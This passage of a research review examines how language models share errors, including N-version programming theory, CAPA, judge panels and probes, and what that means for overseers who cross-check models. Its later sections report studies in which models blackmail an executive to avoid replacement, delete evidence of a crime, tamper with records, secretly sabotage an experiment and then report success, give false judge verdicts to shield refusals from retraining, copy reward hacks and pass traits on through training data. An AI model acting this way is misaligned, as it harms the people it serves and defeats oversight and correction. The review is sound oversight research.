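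The lack of an oracle therefore multiplies the number of tests needed by at most 1/(1 − r), which is 2 at an overlap ratio of 0.5 and 50 at 0.98. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that causes one failure in a million tests, a tester with an oracle needs about 3 million tests. A tester without one needs up to 6 million at a ratio of 0.5 and 150 million at 0.98. The delay can be shorter because the tester may find and repair the other program's fault first, after which every failure of the remaining fault causes a disagreement. If the ratio is 1, comparing the programs never reveals either fault.

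Partial overlap between faults is encouraging because the versions still disagree on inputs where only one of them fails. Knight reports that faults with identical failure behaviour were very rare in the launch interceptor programs. It was much more common for two faults to cause the same wrong output on some inputs and separate failures on others. Ron and colleagues' tests of coding agents on the same problem are less encouraging, because 16 of the agents' programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

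Repeated comparison also makes agreement weaker evidence that the programs are correct. As a team repairs the faults that cause disagreements, a growing share of the remaining faults are shared between programs. After exhaustive comparison, the programs never disagree, but they may still fail identically. The report therefore criticises an earlier analysis for assuming that two programs are always less likely to fail identically than to disagree. Developers who trained a model until it always matched its reference version would have the same problem, because both models would make any remaining errors.

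### Two checks with one definition

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a satellite project in which two checks could not disagree. The project's program looked for contradictions between two public catalogues of objects in space. To guard against mistakes, it calculated seven totals in two ways, first by counting objects in the source files with Python and then by running database queries on a graph with more than two million entries. The program was meant to report an error if any total differed, and it reported that all seven matched.

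Three of the totals were wrong. The worst was the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other as gone. The program counted 932, while Rovai's best later figure is 220. Both methods had imported the same list of status codes for objects that were gone, and both treated every other code as "still in orbit". But in one catalogue, a code describes the event that ended a phase of an object's flight. That catalogue's record for the spacecraft Gemini 8 ends when the craft docked with another vehicle, while the other catalogue records its landing. Both records are right, but the program counted them as a contradiction. Docking and attachment accounted for 500 of the 932 cases.

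The two methods used different languages and data structures, so a comparison could have caught a coding error in either one. But both relied on the same interpretation of the status codes, so comparing them could not reveal a mistake in that interpretation. The overlap ratio for such mistakes is 1, and more tests would not have helped. A third check counted the same entries in the same graph, so it was not independent confirmation, even though its total of 3,564 equalled the sum of six of the seven counts.

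Rovai found the mistake by reading the catalogue's documentation and published a corrected figure of 261, which was also wrong. It treated 42 objects that had exploded or collided as destroyed, but a file that the program had never read showed that 40 of them were still in orbit in a later phase. The file did not establish what happened to the other two. Checks that Rovai had built after the first mistake did not flag the second.

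Rovai then showed the original faulty code to three Claude models and asked them for a second way to calculate the total. Some requests called for an independent method, and others also forbade shared code. Of the 75 programs the models wrote, 72 returned 932. Of the other three, one failed to read the data and returned zero, and two stopped without giving a total. One of those two listed the status codes that the original program had never classified, including the codes for docking, explosion and collision. Thirty of the requests included the catalogue's definitions of the codes, and 29 of the resulting programs still returned 932. This was one task with models from one developer, and none of the models could look up the missing file.

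## How often language models make the same mistakes

Comparing two language models can't reveal a mistake that both make in the same way. Researchers can measure how often models share mistakes by giving many models questions with known answers. The questions usually concern facts, reasoning or the meaning of a text, so these studies measure mistakes, not misaligned conduct.

### Agreement beyond what accuracy produces

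Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that they share mistakes. Goel and colleagues designed a measure that allows for this, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For each multiple-choice question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to an option, then add up the products for all the options. The sum is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The observed agreement is the average of this sum over all questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has m options, then:

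expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

The first term is agreement on the right option, and the second is agreement on a wrong one, assuming each wrong option is equally likely to be chosen.

Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 70% on questions with four options. Their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, their CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. For two models at 90%, expected agreement is 0.813, and an observed agreement of 0.86 also gives a CAPA of 0.25. The second pair agrees more often mainly because both models are usually right.

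Unlike error correlation, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, just as an overseer comparing them would. It also uses the models' probabilities, so if two models are each nearly tied between the same two answers and pick different ones, CAPA doesn't count this as a complete disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group, using only pairs from different developers. On both sets of questions, CAPA rose with accuracy. More accurate models can still make fewer shared mistakes in total. Suppose two models' error rates each fall from 30% to 10% while their error correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.50. The share of questions that both get wrong falls from 14% to 5.5%, but coverage, the share of one model's errors that the other exposes, also falls, from 53% to 45%.

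Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They used existing records from two public leaderboards. The one run by the company HuggingFace covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% of the time on Helm. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time, respectively.

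The researchers then used a regression to estimate how this figure varies with what two models have in common. The table combines their coefficients into predictions for several kinds of pair.

| Pair of models | Same wrong answer when both err, HuggingFace | Same wrong answer when both err, Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nothing listed below in common | 40% | 60% |
| Average accuracy, same company | 46% | 62% |
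| Average accuracy, same base architecture | 47% | Not available |
| Different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 45% | 74% |

On Helm, the models' accuracy mattered much more than whether they came from the same company. Two accurate models from competing developers would be more likely to give the same wrong answers than two average models from one developer. On HuggingFace, where many of the models are fine-tunes of a few bases, shared origins mattered slightly more.

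In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65, although Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective.

The format of a test can also create similar errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter. The pattern depended on one small model, so it probably doesn't explain averages over hundreds of models. However, two models that both favour option A when guessing would appear to share a misconception.

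### Judges that repeat the mistakes they are judging

Shared mistakes distort the scores that one model gives another. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to up to 8,707 questions. The judges had no answer key, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

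For every judge, the marks rose with the CAPA between the judge and the model it was marking, with an average correlation of 0.84, so favouritism within a family does not fully explain the pattern. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models deserve better marks and also resemble the judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. If the judge and another model choose the same wrong option, the judge counts it as right. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. An overseer who uses an older model to check its stronger successor could underrate the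 successor for the same reason.

### Whether a different model family helps

An obvious remedy is to choose a checking model from another family (a line of models from one developer). Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model judged whether claims from five datasets were true. The datasets covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one statement follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews.

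The researchers read each model's verdict from the probability it gave to answering "yes" and from probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers its network computes while processing a claim) to predict whether the claim is true. Two models might give the same wrong answer but represent the claim differently inside, in which case probes could reveal errors that comparing the answers would miss.

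Probes reduced false agreement, the rate at which both models accept a false claim. The rate was 30.2% for the models' own answers, partly because the models answered "yes" too readily. After the researchers adjusted the threshold so that the answers accepted as many claims as the probes did, the rate was 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for one type of probe. This remaining improvement came from the probe's greater accuracy. If the two models' errors were independent, both would accept 9.3% of false claims using answers and 5.4% using probes. Correlation between the errors added 4.0 percentage points for answers and almost as much, 3.7 points, for probes. The error correlation was 0.25 for answers and 0.28 for probes.

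The comparison of families used two types of probe, which differ in how the researchers fit them to the activations.

| Probe | Pair of models | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation with both types of probe, but false agreement fell slightly with mass-mean probes and rose slightly with logistic probes. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the models' individual error rates account for the rest. The rise may also be an artefact. Two families contained only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, false agreement with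 logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. With mass-mean probes, the reduction of about one percentage point remained, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers compared only models of similar size.

False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, a much wider spread than between these averages. An overseer would learn more by testing a pair on questions with known answers than by checking who developed the models.

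Results for newer models are similar. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of subjects, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

### What a panel of models adds

If one checking model shares too many errors with the model it checks, an overseer might add more checking models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this helps, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as the right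 answer.

Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics to convert the nine votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the number of effective votes can't exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%.

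The result was similar, between 1.99 and 2.48 effective votes, on two other collections of sentences and on a task where judges chose the better of two responses. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike, reducing the effective votes from 2.18 to 1.94.

These figures are discouraging for voting, but less so for finding errors. The majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 pairs, and at least one judge dissented on about 90% of those. But a reviewer who followed up every dissent would have had to read 681 pairs. The judges were unanimous on the other 319 and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If the judges had erred independently, only about 0.02% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong.

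All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but on 22 of these they split between the two wrong labels, so a comparison would still have flagged them. Browsing agents may offer more such cases, because their questions have many possible wrong answers. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of models that search the web, all five models with their own search tools failed on 244 of 423 questions, but they did not necessarily give the same wrong answer.

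An overseer cannot work out how often all the models on a panel will fail together from how often each pair does. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three get the first question wrong, and on each of the other questions only one model is wrong, a different one each time. In another, all three get the first question right, and on each of the other questions two models are wrong, a different pair each time. In both cases, every model is wrong on half the questions and every pair has an error correlation of zero. Yet all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

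Chen proves this point in general and measures its consequences on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%. The format of the questions also mattered, because a large group of models answering multiple-choice questions is likely to include one that guesses right. When Chen removed the options from graduate-level science questions, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7%.

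### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

All these measurements require known answers, which overseers often lack. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them, called the consistency floor. It uses pairs of claims where exactly one must be true, such as the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater. A model that accepts both has made an error, and overseers can see this without knowing which claim is false. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

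Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim on ten of them, so the actual rate of false agreement is 10%. On six of those ten pairs, both models also accept the true claim. An overseer can count these six contradictions without any labels, which gives a consistency floor of 6%. On the other four pairs, at least one model accepts only the false claim, so the models share no contradiction and the overseer can't distinguish their agreement from agreement on the truth.

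The floor measures contradictions, so it approaches zero for models that rarely contradict themselves, even if they share many errors. When such a model errs, it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. In the experiments, shared contradictions accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement when the researchers took the models' answers at face value. Much of this came from the models' tendency to say "yes", and correcting for it lowered the share to between 30% and 78%. With mass-mean probes trained on both claims of each pair, the share was 5% on questions about a passage. Training models to be consistent could therefore hide their shared errors without removing them.

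Better analysis of the same verdicts cannot raise the lower bound. If both models accept a claim and reject its opposite, their verdicts are the same whether both models are right or both are wrong.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a similar limit for judges that give numerical scores. Suppose three judges score a long answer at 7, 8 and 9 and a short one at 5, 6 and 7. The long answer may deserve an 8 and the short one a 6. Or both may deserve a 7, with every judge adding a point for length and taking one away for brevity. The scores and the differences between the judges are the same either way. To tell the two explanations apart, the overseer needs outside evidence of quality or an additional assumption. The consistency floor relies on one such assumption, that exactly one claim in each pair is true.

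Disagreement among judges can therefore be a misleading guide to their reliability. In Afrin and Shihab's model, a judge's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part. With J judges:

- The variance of the average score's error is Var(shared) + Var(individual)/J.
- The expected disagreement is Var(individual) × (J − 1)/J.

The second expression does not include the shared part. Nine judges with a shared variance of 4 and an individual variance of 1 have a disagreement of 0.89, and their average has an error variance of 4.11. Nine judges with no shared error and an individual variance of 4 disagree four times as much, but their average has an error variance of 0.44.

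Selection makes shared errors more damaging. If a system generates many answers and keeps the one that its judges score highest on average, it tends to pick answers that all the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab give an upper bound on this overrating, leaving aside errors that affect every answer equally. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so choosing from 1,000 answers instead of ten raises it by a factor of about 1.7.

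In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of the five model judges gave higher scores on average than human experts did. Averaging those four judges' scores would not have removed this leniency, and the researchers could detect it only because they had the experts' scores. A stronger model is an imperfect substitute for experts. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in a reference judge look exactly like an error shared by all the judges under test. They suggest using two references with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

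Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on two models' activations to identify false claims that both models accepted. Given one false and one true claim that both accepted, the detector rated the false one more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claim, but only about 65% of the time on a new dataset. Using both models' activations gave no advantage over using the better model's alone. Probes that the researchers trained simply to recognise true claims did better, at 90%.

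### Why the mistakes coincide

Developers train on overlapping collections of web text, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models fresh from pretraining can repeat factual errors in their training text. Shared data is therefore a plausible cause of shared errors, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different text. Goel and colleagues found some of this indirect evidence by comparing two Falcon models from one developer. One was a transformer, the usual design for language models, and the other used an alternative design called Mamba. Before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the CAPA between them was 0.06, compared with less than 0.02 between the Mamba model and transformers from two other developers. Coming from the same developer seems to have mattered more than having the same design.

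There is somewhat better evidence that post-training makes models' mistakes more alike. The CAPA between the Falcon transformer and a Llama model was 0.04 before instruction tuning and 0.17 after. With a Mistral model, it rose from 0.02 to 0.16. Across the 130 models, similarity also increased more steeply with accuracy among tuned models than among base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. But according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, post-training also corrects some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It may therefore remove some widespread errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

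Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output, could pass on mistakes directly. The most suggestive case, from Kim and colleagues, involves Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both models failed on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Two closely related Llama models matched on only 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the Google and Writer models. Common web text alone could hardly produce such a match, but it is unclear from the figures whether the cause was distillation, a shared base model or something else. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to exclude the effects of distillation, but this would not rule it out between companies.

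Hard questions would make errors coincide even if the models had nothing in common, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs. Researchers disagree about how much this explains. Gorbett and colleagues think errors probably cluster on claims that are hard for every model, which would explain why switching to a different model family helps so little. Kohli estimated that difficulty accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer scale. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and an item that people find easy may still mislead every model. Goel and colleagues measured it by how many models failed, and found that similarity, as measured by CAPA, was almost the same on easy and hard questions. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain why more accurate models are more similar, although it could still contribute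 to the overlap at every level of accuracy.

Models that share nothing else can also make the same mistake because a wrong option is tempting. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies, 14 models tended to choose the same wrong option when they erred. In Arabic, options that nearly matched the right answer accounted for 34% of the errors and the least related options for 27%. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, errors were spread almost evenly. Models may need some competence in a subject before they find the same wrong options plausible, which fits the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors.

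Some answers counted as shared mistakes may be correct or defensible, because the labels themselves can be wrong or debatable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by one judging model and found that three language models repeated them in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would be expected. One explanation it considers is that the marking criteria clearly supported one answer but the official label gave another. In Kohli's study, "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of sentence pairs, but overuse of it accounted for about half of the errors on pairs where every judge was wrong. The models may have used a broader definition of contradiction than the human annotators. Faulty or debatable labels can't explain all the overlap, however. On Gorbett and colleagues' simplest factual claims, where labels are almost free of error, the error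 correlation was still 0.28 for the models' answers and 0.36 for mass-mean probes.

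## Misaligned behaviour that several models share

Suppose a company gives the same job to agents from two developers, and both delete a record that the law requires the company to keep. Comparing their work reveals no difference. If the deletions have a shared cause, such as similar training, this is a common-mode failure of alignment. Studies of shared factual errors can't show how often this happens, because a model can recognise that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Measuring it requires tests that give several models the same opportunity to misbehave.

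### Blackmail by sixteen models

In 2025, a team from Anthropic and other institutions gave 16 models from seven developers access to the email of a fictional company. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, each model's mission was to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model then read that the company was dropping this aim, that an updated model would replace it immediately, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It also learned that the company's decision makers were unavailable and would not change their minds.

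Every model threatened to expose the executive in at least some runs. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The researchers concluded that the behaviour was not specific to one company's approach. They also acknowledged deliberately limiting the models to a choice between failure and harm, a situation that is rare in real work.

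The models' behaviour depended heavily on the details of the scenario. VentureBeat reports that the threat of replacement and the conflict over the mission were each enough to produce harmful behaviour, and that without either, all but one of the models behaved harmlessly. Explicit orders, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, cut blackmail from 96% to 37%. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it thought it was being tested.

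If an overseer ran GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta once each on this scenario, both would blackmail the executive 64% of the time, and only one would do so 32% of the time. Two runs of GPT-4.1 would differ just as often, so here comparing it with another developer's model is no more informative than running it twice.

The scenario also resembles the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Suppose an office agent faces such a threat in one task out of 10,000, and two models each use blackmail 80% of the time when it happens and never otherwise. Each model then uses blackmail on 0.008% of tasks, and both do on 0.0064%. That is 10,000 times the rate expected if the two models behaved independently, because the same rare situation leads both to blackmail.

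### Newer models and the spread between them

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) ran a different test on 16 models in January 2026. An agent monitors staff messages at a fictional trading firm and has orders to protect profits and obey the chief executive. It reads that an employee has found evidence of fraud, has gone to confront the chief executive and is now bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then asks the agent to delete the employee's messages.

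Twelve of the sixteen models deleted evidence in at least half of their ten runs. Seven of the twelve, each from a different company, did so in every run, and comparing any two of them would have shown agreement every time. The other four of the sixteen (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2) never deleted evidence.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from six developers, running each model 20 times per scenario. In one scenario, a founder who is closing a start-up asks an agent to tidy the company's records, which show a suspicious payment of $35,000 to the founder. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In another, an agent at an AI company has to run a training experiment it has objected to. In a third, an agent is given evidence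 that its company has published a misleading safety result, and the researchers check whether the agent sends confidential information to outsiders.

The table shows what would happen if an overseer picked two of the tested models at random and ran each once, calculated from the published counts on the assumption that the runs are independent.

| Unwanted act | Models tested | Share of all runs | Both models do it | If one does it, chance that the other does not |
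|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting evidence of a crime (Rivasseau) | 16 | 66% | 42% | 36% |
| Tampering with company records | 13 | 46% | 20% | 57% |
| Interfering with the experiment, openly or secretly | 12 | 42% | 17% | 59% |
| Interfering secretly | 12 | 5% | 0.04% | 99% |
| Leaking confidential information | 13 | 3% | 0.1% | 97% |

These rates describe a few scenarios, not models' behaviour in general. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank models, because they refined the scenarios by repeatedly testing particular models, and a model's low rate may mean only that nobody found the version of the scenario that would affect it.

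Still, the results in Rivasseau's test depended heavily on which models were compared, and the developer's name was a poor guide to which pairs would disagree. Comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2 would have exposed the deletion every time, although both come from OpenAI, while comparing GPT-4.1 with xAI's Grok 3 would never have exposed it.

A majority vote could also flag the wrong model. If the overseer ran three of Rivasseau's models chosen at random, at least two would delete the evidence about 74% of the time. In nearly half of all such trials, exactly one model would leave the messages alone, so an overseer who suspected the model that disagreed with the other two would suspect the one that behaved properly.

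Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did. Comparison should work well when one model behaves so differently from the rest, but only if the overseer compares evidence that shows the difference. In one run, Gemini replaced the experiment's data with zeros and then reported that the training had completed successfully. The difference was in the files that the training program loaded, since an honest agent might have written much the same report.

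### Judges that share the objection

Two models can also fail together when one is supposed to check the other. Lynch and colleagues gave judge models 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to follow an instruction, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The judges had to say whether the model had complied with its operator, and the right answer was always no. The researchers also told the judges in the prompt that the developer would use "non-compliant" verdicts to train such behaviour out of future models.

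Five Claude judges gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of their verdicts, and some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to protect the refusal. When told instead that "compliant" answers would be used to discourage the behaviour, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 3% of the time, down from 74%. The records had not changed, so the judge was evidently responding to the consequences of its answer.

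Judges from four other developers were wrong in only 1% to 14% of their verdicts under the original prompt. An overseer who compared several Claude judges would often have seen them agree on a false answer, while a judge from another developer would usually have exposed it. Switching developers therefore helped much more here than researchers have found it does for factual errors. However, Lynch and colleagues chose records involving values that Claude models tend to defend, and did not look equally hard for cases that might sway the other judges.

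### Shared gaps and shared rewards

Anthropic's later work on the blackmail scenario suggests why models from different developers might misbehave alike. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of Claude's behaviour to a gap in its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations without the tools an agent uses. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI systems in its pretraining text, probably science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

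Other developers also pretrain on public text, and if their safety training had the same gap, their models could have fallen back on the same stories. This is an inference, because the experiments used only Claude models. A related theoretical analysis, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), concludes that many alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions.

Training rewards are another possible common cause. If two developers reward agents for passing tests that the agents can edit, both may end up with agents that edit tests, even if the developers' written principles forbid it. Similarly, in N-version programming, a mistaken specification can put the same fault into every program.

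The evidence that rewards have this effect across developers is indirect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models. The original exploited flaws in the tests in 0.6% of cases, and a variant with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The review calls this comparison suggestive, and the comparison covers only one pair of models. Kutasov and colleagues give an example of a flawed grader. They tried to use the preference model, which scores responses during Claude's training, to select good training examples. This worked worse than having another model remove the bad examples, and they think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how an agent should behave in such dilemmas.

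There is better evidence that flawed tasks lead many models to cheat. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that its automated check flagged most runs for cheating on one task, while no agent cheated on another, which was based on competition mathematics. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which come from two Chinese developers, also mostly cheated in the same way, with the agent turning test questions into training examples in 22 of their 24 cases. GPT models cheated less and usually in other ways, such as repeating a training run with different random seeds and keeping the best score. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on 20 coding tasks and found that more of them tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks. If cheating depends this much on the task, separately trained models will tend to cheat on the same ones.

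A grading rule can lead separate agents to the same misaligned behaviour even without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used the contradictory programming tasks of Zhong and colleagues, in which an agent can pass every test only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed the agent to stop and report the problem. Among agents with no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated when they also read a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. At those rates, two agents acting independently would both cheat about 19% of the time with the sentence and 0.3% without it.

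### Agents that see one another's work

Vaid mainly investigated whether agents learn to cheat from each other. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents running six commercial models, though about 16,000 of them ran one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of that model's agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which was labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

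Other experiments varied how many accepted cheats the record contained. With none in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 17%. A single accepted cheat raised these rates to 86% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models, because Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

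Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. A reviewing agent rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be true: an "accepted" label works as permission, and the code shows agents a method that passes.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of this gap may come from the problems, since all the agents in a network worked on the same one and some may be easier to cheat on. The experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

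Two agents provide independent evidence only if neither has seen the other's work. Suppose an agent cheats 7% of the time and the tests accept its code. A second agent that works alone would behave honestly in 93% of the cases where the first cheats, and comparing the two would expose the cheating. If the second agent has read the accepted code, it would behave honestly in only 6% of those cases. Checking for matching text might not reveal the copying either, because in Vaid's first experiment every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

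An overseer comparing versions should therefore keep them in separate workspaces and compare their work before any of them can read the others'. A shared code repository or set of notes is enough for one version to influence another. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, which brought the rate down to 39%.

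### Traits passed on through training data

One model can also influence another without the two working together. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up one of that other model's traits, even though the output is unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated part of their work in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

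The researchers told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They kept 10,000 answers that contained only a list of numbers in the right format. They used these to fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction about the animal. A control student trained on numbers from a copy that had never received the instruction. They then asked both students to name a favourite animal.

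The trained students named most of the target animals more often than the controls did. The effect was larger for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen became less likely to name three of the ten animals, and a Mistral model showed almost no effect for any trait. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish one teacher's numbers from the control numbers, so a person inspecting the data would probably have found nothing wrong.

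In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They used small models whose developers had published several variants, and counted the students that favoured the target animal more than any control did.

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
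|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting parameters nor order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the same architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, but Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the parameters.

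This matters for anyone who compares fine-tunes of the same base model. Suppose a company trains two customer-service models on answers written by a third, all from the same base, and the third habitually hides its mistakes. The company removes every answer that mentions a mistake. Both new models could still pick up the habit, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it. Comparing either with the base might, if someone tries an input that triggers the habit. This example goes beyond the evidence above, which concerns favourite animals and politicians. Cloud and colleagues also studied misaligned teachers, but van der Weijden and colleagues did not repeat that part.

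*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones. A developer who trains each release partly on the previous one's output could therefore pass the same fault through successive versions.

### The correlation nobody has measured

These studies show that different models can misbehave in the same way, but not how often they do so across the situations an agent might meet. To measure this, researchers would have to give many models the same large set of opportunities to misbehave and calculate the error correlation ρ for each pair, as they have for factual questions. No one appears to have done this for agents. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured shared wrong answers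 among 38 models, but only on questions with fixed answers, and left agents that use tools to future work.

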